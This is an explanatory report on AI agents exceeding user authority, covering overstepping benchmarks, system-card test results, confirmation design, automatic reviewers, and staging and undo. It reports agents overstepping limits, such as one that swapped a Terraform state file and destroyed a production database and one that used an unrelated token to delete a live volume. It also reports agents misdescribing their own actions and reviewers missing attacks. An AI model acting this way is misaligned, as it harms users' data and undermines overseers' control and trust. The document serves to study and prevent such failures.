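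The researchers chose the scenarios to find as much overstepping as they could. They began with 1,000 scenarios that combined 24 kinds of overstepping with five ways of expressing the user's consent, from an explicit yes to silence. A sampling program gave every kind at least 15 runs, then used the remaining runs for the combinations where the agent being tested had already overstepped most. It also added one or two small pressures to each scenario, in the wording of the request or in the files. The 19.51% therefore measures how often SNARE could provoke overstepping, and Qu and colleagues say it isn't an everyday rate.

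SNARE also counts more things as overstepping. It flags a run if the agent added or removed any file unasked, even one the user would have accepted. An agent that leaves a harmless log behind could fail under this rule. The difference between the two benchmarks shows up clearly when the model stays the same:

| Product running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
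| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Both studies conclude that the product around the model matters more than the model, but disagree about which product is safest. OpenHands ranks best in the first and worst in the second. The first paper attributed its low rate to its habit of asking before continuing, and the second casts doubt on that explanation. The new rule about added files and the sampling may together explain much of the change, but the researchers didn't separate their effects. A deployer shouldn't choose a product based on either ranking.

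### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The job used Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform's only record of what it has built is a state file.

Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes what happened next:

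1. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised keeping them separate.
2. The state file was still on an old computer. Terraform found no record of any existing systems and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list and cancelled, but some duplicates already existed.
3. Grigorev told the agent to find the new duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's own commands.
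4. Meanwhile Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the deletion that way and would run "terraform destroy", which would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

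The command removed the database, the network and the servers behind the course platform, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but on its own it would have left Grigorev with only a tedious cleanup. The agent had permission to delete a few particular things, but it used a command that deletes everything in the state file, and this destroyed the database. The agent had itself changed the file's contents. Before running a destroy command, Terraform can list what it will remove, and that list would have included the database.

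Grigorev upgraded to a faster AWS support plan around midnight, which added about 10% to the monthly bill. AWS staff found a backup that customers couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev wrote that the loss would otherwise have been permanent for the older courses. This was a class R3 recovery in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, because it depended entirely on what someone at another company could find.

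Grigorev took the blame for relying too much on the agent and on untested backups. Agents no longer run Terraform commands, and Grigorev reviews every plan by hand. The state file is now in shared storage, Terraform can't reach some of the backups, and a nightly job restores a copy of the database to test it. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev favoured limiting what an agent can access over trying to block every dangerous command. The incident supports this, because the agent couldn't have deleted the courses with a login that covered only the new website.

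### How developers test for destructive actions

OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes how OpenAI trained it with a simulated user who kept making edits that conflicted with its work, and rewarded it for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to Codex CLI for the model to resolve such conflicts with the user before continuing.

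In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added a harder test. After a long task, the agent has to undo its own changes while keeping a simulated user's work. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own work perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
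| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex generally left users' edits alone in the first test, but it preserved almost none of them when it had to undo its own changes. OpenAI says it trained its agents to undo their own changes after long tasks while protecting the user's. GPT-5.5 scored much higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking at undoing its own work, but only slightly higher at preserving the user's. Most of the improvement in preserving users' work had come with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

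Scores for avoiding overwrites then fell slightly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round of testing. The smaller Terra and Luna models scored 0.81 and 0.73. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions for this test, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that it could work more independently. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, though it rarely did so.

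An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for avoiding overwrites, so the card's second measure is more informative. It counts only runs in which the model both kept the user's changes and did the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. Even when Sol kept the user's changes, it did the task correctly only about half the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a different test, in which models worked in email, sales and project management software with deliberately ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. Both more often sent something to an outsider without authorisation, Sol in 12.9% of cases and Astra in 1.7%. When OpenAI gave the models its usual policy on when to ask for approval, neither took a destructive action, but Sol still sent unauthorised messages in 8.4% of cases.

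Anthropic classes similar behaviour as recklessness, meaning ignoring explicit or common-sense limits on actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this was Anthropic's main alignment concern about the model. The summary describes Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model up to then, but also the one that posed the greatest risk of this kind, partly because a more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong.

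Each company designs its own tests, so comparing their scores doesn't show whose models are more careful with a user's files. The two independent benchmarks give conflicting results. In Codex CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped less often than GPT-5.3-Codex on OverEager-Gen (5.4% against 13.8%) but more often on SNARE (11.2% against 6.4%).

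## Confirmation requests and whether people read them

A harness can ask for confirmation at a commit point, which means asking the principal to approve a specific action before it happens. Agents that consult their users overstep less often, but a confirmation protects Dana only if it shows what the agent is about to do and she reads it.

### What a request must show

On Thursday, with the price letter ready, Dana's agent could show her this:

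> The assistant wants to use "send_campaign". Allow?

She can't tell from this which letter will go out, to whom, or with what percentage. She did ask for something to go out today, so she will probably click "Allow". A better request would be:

> Send "Our new prices" to 1,200 customers now?
>
> - Prices rise 6% from the first of next month. The largest monthly bill goes from $2,500 to $2,650.
> - On Tuesday you wrote, "let me sleep on the number before anything goes out."
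> - I'm assuming that "let's get this out today" lifts that hold, and that you don't want to phone anyone first.
> - Nobody can recall the emails once they are sent.
>
> Buttons: "Send 1,200 emails" or "Keep as a draft"

If Dana approves this, her consent is informed, because she has seen the action, the recipients, the amounts and what she can't undo. She has also seen the agent's assumptions, which would otherwise be hard for her to discover. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft research agent that looked up ticket prices in Seattle. The agent treated the user as a Washington resident at the children's museum, which lists all its prices on one page, but as a visitor from elsewhere at the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box.

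The harness should take the facts in a confirmation request from the tool call, because a model's account of its own actions can be wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study in which this was the most common kind of agent error. One agent listed "click July 4th" as its action, but the screenshot showed it had selected July 9th.

Similarly, *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' public Cloudscape Design System guidelines, recommends listing the affected items, the consequences and whether the change is permanent, and labelling the button with the action, such as "Delete". However, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in use show a raw command on a single line, and a bare "Allow this action?" makes the user guess what they are approving. *Don't Let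 AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of a request matters. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 actions by a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to get summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless, but the file contains the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

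| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

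Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may also have helped, but with 20 people per group, the adjusted difference could be anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Half the actions were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, yet even with the best design they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe ones. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequence before a request could show it. The researchers' own monitor detected 89% of violations in a separate test, so about one in nine would never have appeared in a request.

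### One approval for one action

Suppose the mail service is down when Dana clicks "Send 1,200 emails", and Luis changes the price sheet to 8% before the emails go out. As with the scheduled pricing page, her approval of 6% has lapsed and the agent has to ask again. It can make the new request quick to read by starting with the change: "The increase is now 8%, not 6%."

A harness can enforce this by storing the exact call that Dana saw and running only that call. The French company Mistral offers developers a version of this, described in its *Human-in-the-loop*. The conversation stops at a pending tool call with its own identifier and fixed inputs, and the developer's software sends back "allow" or "deny" for that identifier. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the inputs change after the review.

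If any change cancels an approval, the agent will sometimes ask again because of a corrected comma. A deployer could cancel approvals only when the recipients, amounts, dates or attachments change, but then somebody has to judge whether a reworded sentence makes a new promise. An extra question is a small inconvenience when the letter is going to 1,200 customers. An approval should also expire after a while, even if nothing in the call has changed, because Dana may have learned something new since she gave it.

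One approval can cover many messages if the request describes them all. "Always allow" buttons are riskier because clicking one approves messages that nobody has written yet. In Work, Mistral's agent for office tasks, this button lets the agent use a function for the rest of the session without asking again, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. If Dana clicks it while approving a reply to one customer, and the same function sends all her mail, she also approves every later email the agent sends in that session.

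Products shouldn't infer such a permission from past clicks either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They also want users to be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. If Dana only clicks "Deny", her agent can't tell whether she objects to the hour, the percentage or the idea of telling customers by email.

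### Habituation and slips

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. In a 2018 study, Anthony Vance, Anderson and others scanned people and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined during the week but partly recovered between days.

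The same team also ran a three-week field experiment with people who were installing apps on their phones, because a brain scan can't show whether people make worse decisions. Participants heeded the apps' permission warnings less as the weeks passed. In both the scanner and the field, the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested another remedy, briefly blocking the risky option in a dialog box to draw attention to one field. Participants dismissed the same dialog repeatedly while that field contained nothing useful, and then the researchers put critical information there. People who saw versions that blocked the option were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw the plain one.

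Habit can also cause slips, in which a practised routine takes over and a person does something they didn't intend. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), the psychologist Donald Norman gave the example of a user who asks a computer to delete a file, confirms twice that they are certain, and then realises it was the wrong file. The questions didn't prevent the mistake because the user confirmed that they wanted to delete a file without checking its name.

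Dana could make the same slip. If she approves 40 replies a day with the same button, she may click it on the price letter before she notices that the letter is going to 1,200 people. A second "Are you sure?" would only add a click to the routine. The agent could instead have her type the number of recipients, which would make her look at it. Typing the number would also become a habit if the agent required it for every reply, so the agent should keep it for rare actions such as mass email.

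The same thing may happen when people review agents' work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Over the same period, approval of code written by people fell, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits this pattern, but records of past reviews can't fully rule out that reviewers had learned which changes need a close look.

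### What acceptance rates show

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic thinks many users are approving commands by reflex.

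A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five of them are dangerous. A user who reads every request and rejects the five dangerous ones accepts 99.5%, while a user who accepts everything unread accepts 100%. Comparing acceptance rates for commands and plans doesn't prove it either, since a user can reject a harmless plan because they prefer another one.

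The rate also leaves out other ways people keep control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 developers described work that begins before they write a prompt, such as planning the task with the agent and limiting what it can do.

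Planting a bad request and seeing who catches it is more informative. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work with Claude Code. Once in each session, the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If Dana caught errors as rarely as the testers did, asking about the price letter would prevent only about $1 of the $8 expected loss.

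The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so people working on their own code would probably be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want a low figure, since it was about to replace most of these requests with an automatic reviewer. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake early and late in a session.

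### How well an automatic reviewer does

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. A quick first check tends to block, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flagged. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

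| Test by or for Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees (early version) | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far (early version) | Missed 17% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Blocked 89% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

On the testers' commands, the reviewer did far better than people. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

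The 52 real cases are the most relevant to unfinished instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

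An automatic reviewer would probably stop Dana's agent from deleting her customer list. It might also notice Tuesday's hold, since it reads her messages, but only Dana can say whether "let's get this out today" lifted it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Studies of people supervising agents

Another question is how often a person should check an agent's work during a long task. Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people handle agents' mistakes. The participants typically saw that the final result was wrong, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, explained the correction, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. If people check more often, they spend more time confirming but have fewer steps to search, and the agent has less to redo.

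The researchers turned this into a model that schedules checks to minimize the user's total time. Its inputs are the chance that each step succeeds and the time needed to confirm, search and redo. It works backwards from the last step, finding which next check from each point keeps the total time lowest.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Scheduled checks cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

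The model accounts only for time, and it assumes that a person who checks the work will see whether it is wrong. It therefore suits long tasks whose steps the agent can redo. An email to customers needs a check even if the agent is reliable. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for such high-stakes actions.

Other studies give less reason to expect that people who check will notice a mistake. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Depending on their group, they could edit the agent's plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans contained mistakes. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79–97% trusted each flawed plan.

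Editing a flawed plan for a currency exchange raised success from zero to 10–13%. But editing did harm when the plan was already right, lowering success on an alarm-setting task from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who took part in planning and execution also reported a higher mental load. The agent used GPT-3.5, so its error rates are long out of date, but a newer model's mistaken plans may look even more convincing.

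More information can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. In a test with 12 people, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be chance. When people wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, against 3.6 without it. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since they were based on the agent's mistaken assessment that it had met them. Dana's agent should therefore label its assumptions as assumptions and not put ticks beside them.

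People can actively check an agent's work and still miss defects. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected what an agent had made, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although they found far more of the defects in some tasks than in others.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a web browser, with 48 people on live websites. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but they weren't correspondingly better at stopping the ones that appeared on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent fell for manipulative web designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they stopped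 the agent whenever it did something unexpected. However, they also paid less attention to the rest of the page.

### Fewer requests don't guarantee more careful reading

If people stop reading because they see too many requests, fewer requests should help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

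| Method | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules saw far fewer requests than people asked to approve every action, but they blocked the least overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, against 40% in the group asked about every action. For reading private messages, the figures were 74% and 35%. Perhaps people assumed a request was acceptable because it came from rules they had written, but the study didn't test this.

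The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everybody approved and many real users would welcome. Still, the result suggests that a rule protects people mainly when it settles the decision, which is another reason for Dana to have the harness block mass email.

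### What Mistral and Claude do by default

Mistral's Work asks for confirmation before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. Users can exempt individual functions, and Mistral suggests starting with those that only read. The company advises users to check the recipients, subject, content and destination before they continue. It also warns that pressing the stop button may not prevent an action that has already reached the outside service.

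In August 2026, Anthropic gave people on paid plans the option to let Claude send Gmail messages without approval. Asking for approval remained the default, and administrators of team and company accounts decide whether members may turn off these requests, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*. Some users objected. One wrote that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next", and another worried about revealing costs or a client's intellectual property.

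Mistral's default protects people who never open the settings from sending emails they can't take back. But it requires the same confirmation for a new calendar entry as for a message to a customer, although the user can delete a private entry in seconds. If most requests concern changes that are this easy to undo, users will get used to clicking "Continue" before an important request arrives.

Claude's option to send mail without asking is useful because some people want an agent to answer while they are asleep or driving. Dana, for example, might want it to confirm every coffee order as it comes in. If she would approve all of these messages anyway, asking her first only delays her customers. It is also her mailbox, and she can accept the risk. But permission to send without asking can cover far more than the routine messages that made her turn it on.

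The evidence favours agents asking for confirmation by default before they send email, with exemptions narrow enough to describe, such as "order confirmations to existing customers, using this template". Cloudscape's guidelines recommend a single approval for low-risk changes and an extra confirmation for serious or irreversible ones. Products may be moving away from approval requests, however. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would replace them by default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

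### When the law lets people correct an error

A confirmation can also affect who pays for a mistake. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, some with changes. Section 10 lets an individual escape the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The term is broad enough to include an ordinary web shop's ordering software.

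They must also tell the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying what they received, and not have benefited from it. A seller can't remove this protection in its terms.

Suppose Dana uses an agent to take orders, and a customer types 100 bags of coffee instead of 10. If the agent places the order immediately, the customer can cancel it under this rule. If the agent first shows "100 bags, $1,400. Place this order?" and the customer clicks yes, they lose this protection, although the general law of mistake may still help them. The official commentary on the Act recommends such a confirmation screen.

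The rule covers errors a person makes in dealing with somebody else's system, but not errors by the person's own agent. If Dana asks for 200 boxes and her agent orders 2,000 from Hartwell's web shop, no individual made a mistake in dealing with Hartwell's software. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. Dana would have to rely on other law, Hartwell's goodwill, or a confirmation request in which her own agent showed her the quantity before ordering.

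## Staging and undo windows

Staging and undo windows give a user more time to catch a mistake than a confirmation request does. With staging, an agent prepares an action in full, but the action has no outside effect until somebody releases it in a separate step. An undo window is a period in which somebody can still cancel or reverse an action after ordering it. A staged letter stays unsent if the user ignores it all weekend, while an action with an undo window stands unless somebody cancels or reverses it in time.

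### Five forms of staging

| Staged work | Release step | Who controls the release |
|---|---|---|
| Email draft | Sending it | Anyone who can send from the mailbox |
| Pull request (a set of proposed code changes) | Merging it into the main version | The project's owners, if they require approval |
| Dry run | Running the command for real | Usually whoever ran the preview, often the agent |
| Infrastructure plan | Applying the plan | Anyone with the right cloud credentials |
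| Test environment | Deploying to the live system | Anyone who can start a deployment |

An email draft shows Dana the exact words and recipients, and she can change either before sending. But if the draft is in a shared mailbox, Luis can send it too, perhaps because he thinks she has finished with it.

With a pull request, a reviewer can read every changed line before the code joins the main version. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, and a project's owner can require somebody else's approval before a merge. Without that requirement, an agent with write access can merge its own work. Merging may also put the code into service without the reviewer expecting it. Railway, a hosting company, can deploy a new version whenever someone pushes code to a chosen branch. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a clear on/off setting for this, so users can check in advance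 whether the next push will go live.

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested that online services offer dry runs so that people can see the result of an agent's action before approving it. But some dry runs check only whether the caller has permission to run the command. An agent that can preview a command can usually run it for real by leaving out one option.

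Terraform, the tool that removed Alexey Grigorev's course database, can save a plan of everything it will create, change or destroy, and later apply exactly that plan. The person reading the plan still has to understand, for example, that if a database is marked for replacement, the new one will start empty.

A test environment is a copy of a system for trying out changes. It can reveal problems that no list would show, such as a pricing page that crashes on phones, but only if the copy resembles the original. A test with ten customers won't reveal that Dana's mail service stops at 500.

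All of these forms keep Dana informed, but they restrain her agent only if it can't perform the release step itself. If the agent writes a plan, reads it and applies it, it is only reviewing its own work.

### Agents that draft but never send

The simplest way to keep an agent from releasing its own work is to let it write emails but not send them. Patil and colleagues recommend this kind of limit for irreversible actions. If the agent misreads something or obeys a command that an attacker planted in an email, the result is a bad draft. Dana doesn't have to predict which messages will be risky. The deployer only has to block the sending tool, and checking that block is much easier than checking a model's judgment.

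The objection to having the user review every reply is that it gives the routine work back to her. If the agent drafts 40 replies a day and Dana spends 45 seconds on each, she loses half an hour a day, or ten hours in a month of 20 working days. At $40 an hour, that costs $400. Suppose most of the 800 replies confirm orders, and a wrong one costs $10 to fix. Even if Dana caught every error, the agent would have to get 5% of the replies wrong for her reviews to save as much as they cost. In practice, she would get used to approving replies and miss some errors, and her customers would have to wait until she was back at her desk.

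In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) argue that human attention is the one resource in agent systems that doesn't grow with more computing. L3M, an experimental system from Amazon, therefore lets agents take actions without review if it can undo them or has limited their reach in advance. For other actions, a second model first looks for a safer way to do the same work. If there isn't one, a person sees what the action would do, rather than a raw command, and decides whether to allow it.

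A ban on sending makes most sense for messages where one mistake can do a lot of damage: mass emails, emails to new recipients, and anything that states a price or makes a promise. If Dana exempts order confirmations, ordinary code can check that the agent used the approved template and addressed the email to the customer who placed the order.

### When a reviewed plan goes stale

Suppose Dana has approved a pricing page that an agent is due to publish on Friday. If Luis changes the price sheet to 8% on Thursday, Dana's approval lapses. If he only corrects a spelling mistake on the website, the agent should still publish the page.

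Many tools check only whether something has changed. GitHub can cancel an approval when the author adds new code. In L3M, a person approves the exact contents of a build file, and any later edit cancels the approval. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the system has since changed, though it can miss a change made directly in the cloud account. With a check like this, Luis's spelling correction could stop Friday's publication.

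Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much useful work such checks block. They took 16 operations, such as restarting a job or giving somebody access, and had another program change the data just before each one ran. Some of the changes made the operation unsafe and others didn't matter. In a real database with scripted actions, three checks gave these results:

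| Check at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that stopped the action | Attempts completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | 100% | 29.0% |
| Has the record the agent read changed? | 80% | 38.1% |
| Do the listed conditions still hold? | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three let an unsafe action through on the conditions in the main test. (The last column can't reach 100%, because a good check should stop many of these attempts.) But the condition check missed all five extra hazards that its list didn't cover.

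The check must also be part of the action. When a program checked the data and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of its writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. This is a worst case, because the researchers deliberately timed each change to fall between the two steps.

The harness should also record which version the agent read. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model gave a different version number from the one it had read. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the changed record's new version, so the unsafe action went through.

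For Dana's page, the conditions could be that the increase is still 6%, the starting date hasn't passed and she hasn't placed a new hold. The agent could then publish despite the spelling correction. But it could still publish Luis's half-built delivery page by accident, because none of the conditions covers that page. Checking the conditions and publishing only the files Dana reviewed would be safer.

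### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, another name for a test environment. The founder described what happened in a post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

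1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's host.
2. To do this it needed a token, a string that works like a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
3. The token also worked for every other command that Railway accepted from software. The agent sent a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
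4. The volume held the live database. Its backups were in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a backup from three months earlier. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment system still billed them.

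Railway did have the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the data's recovery on Sunday. Railway's chief executive said the team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. He must have been counting from a later conversation, because Crane had first raised the alarm on Friday. The company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

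Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits on what they could do. But Abdelwahab said that customers could already create tokens limited to a single project or environment, though the setup process didn't make this option obvious. Either way, this token had access to everything in the account.

Railway's dashboard already delayed the same kind of deletion for 48 hours, but requests from software took effect immediately. Within a week, the company extended the delay to those requests. If the delay had already covered them, Crane could have cancelled the deletion and avoided the lost weekend.

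The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the apology from Jason Lemkin's agent, this explanation is weak evidence of what caused its actions. The guess would have been harmless if the agent had been unable to reach the live system. Staging protects real data only when an agent working there can't reach that data. PocketOS had given the agent a test task, but the token on the same computer gave it access to the live system.

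A deployer can test for this by listing every credential in the files an agent can read, including files unrelated to its work, and checking what the most powerful one allows. Backups also need a separate login, or one mistake can delete both the data and its backup.

Crane also wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. But an agent can type a name as easily as it can send a deletion request. Approval by email works only if the agent can't read the mailbox, so it wouldn't protect Dana.

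Test messages can also reach real people if the test uses real addresses. In June 2021 HBO Max accidentally sent a message titled "Integration Test Email #1" to part of its mailing list. If Dana's agent tests the price letter with a copy of the customer list, it should first replace every address with one of hers.

### Three things called undo

A button labelled "Undo" can do three quite different things.

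| | Delayed execution | Exact restoration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gmail's Undo Send | Bringing back an old version of a draft | Cancelling a hotel room for a fee |
| What has happened before the undo | Nothing outside | A change to something the user controls | An action that others may have relied on |
| What remains afterwards | Nothing | Nothing, if nobody saw the change or built on it | A cost or a record, and anything others learned |
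| When it stops working | At a fixed time | When the saved version is gone or somebody relies on the change | When the other party's terms say so |

*Prefer undo to confirmation steps* notes that Undo Send only delays sending an email. Railway's 48-hour window similarly delays deletion, so the data still exists until the window ends.

Delay is the strongest of the three for actions that leave Dana's control, because nobody else has to cooperate. It makes the action happen later, which rules it out for a reply in a live chat. Restoration has no drawbacks until somebody needs it, and it suits files and databases, though earlier experiments found that it can put colleagues' later work at risk. Compensation is for cases where neither delay nor restoration is possible.

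*Cordon* (2026) describes a system for agents that use tools. While the agent works, the system holds back any effects meant for outsiders and can restore local files. It releases the outside effects only after checking them against the user's current intent and the agent's authority. After release, it can only record an effect or try to compensate for it.

### Sagas

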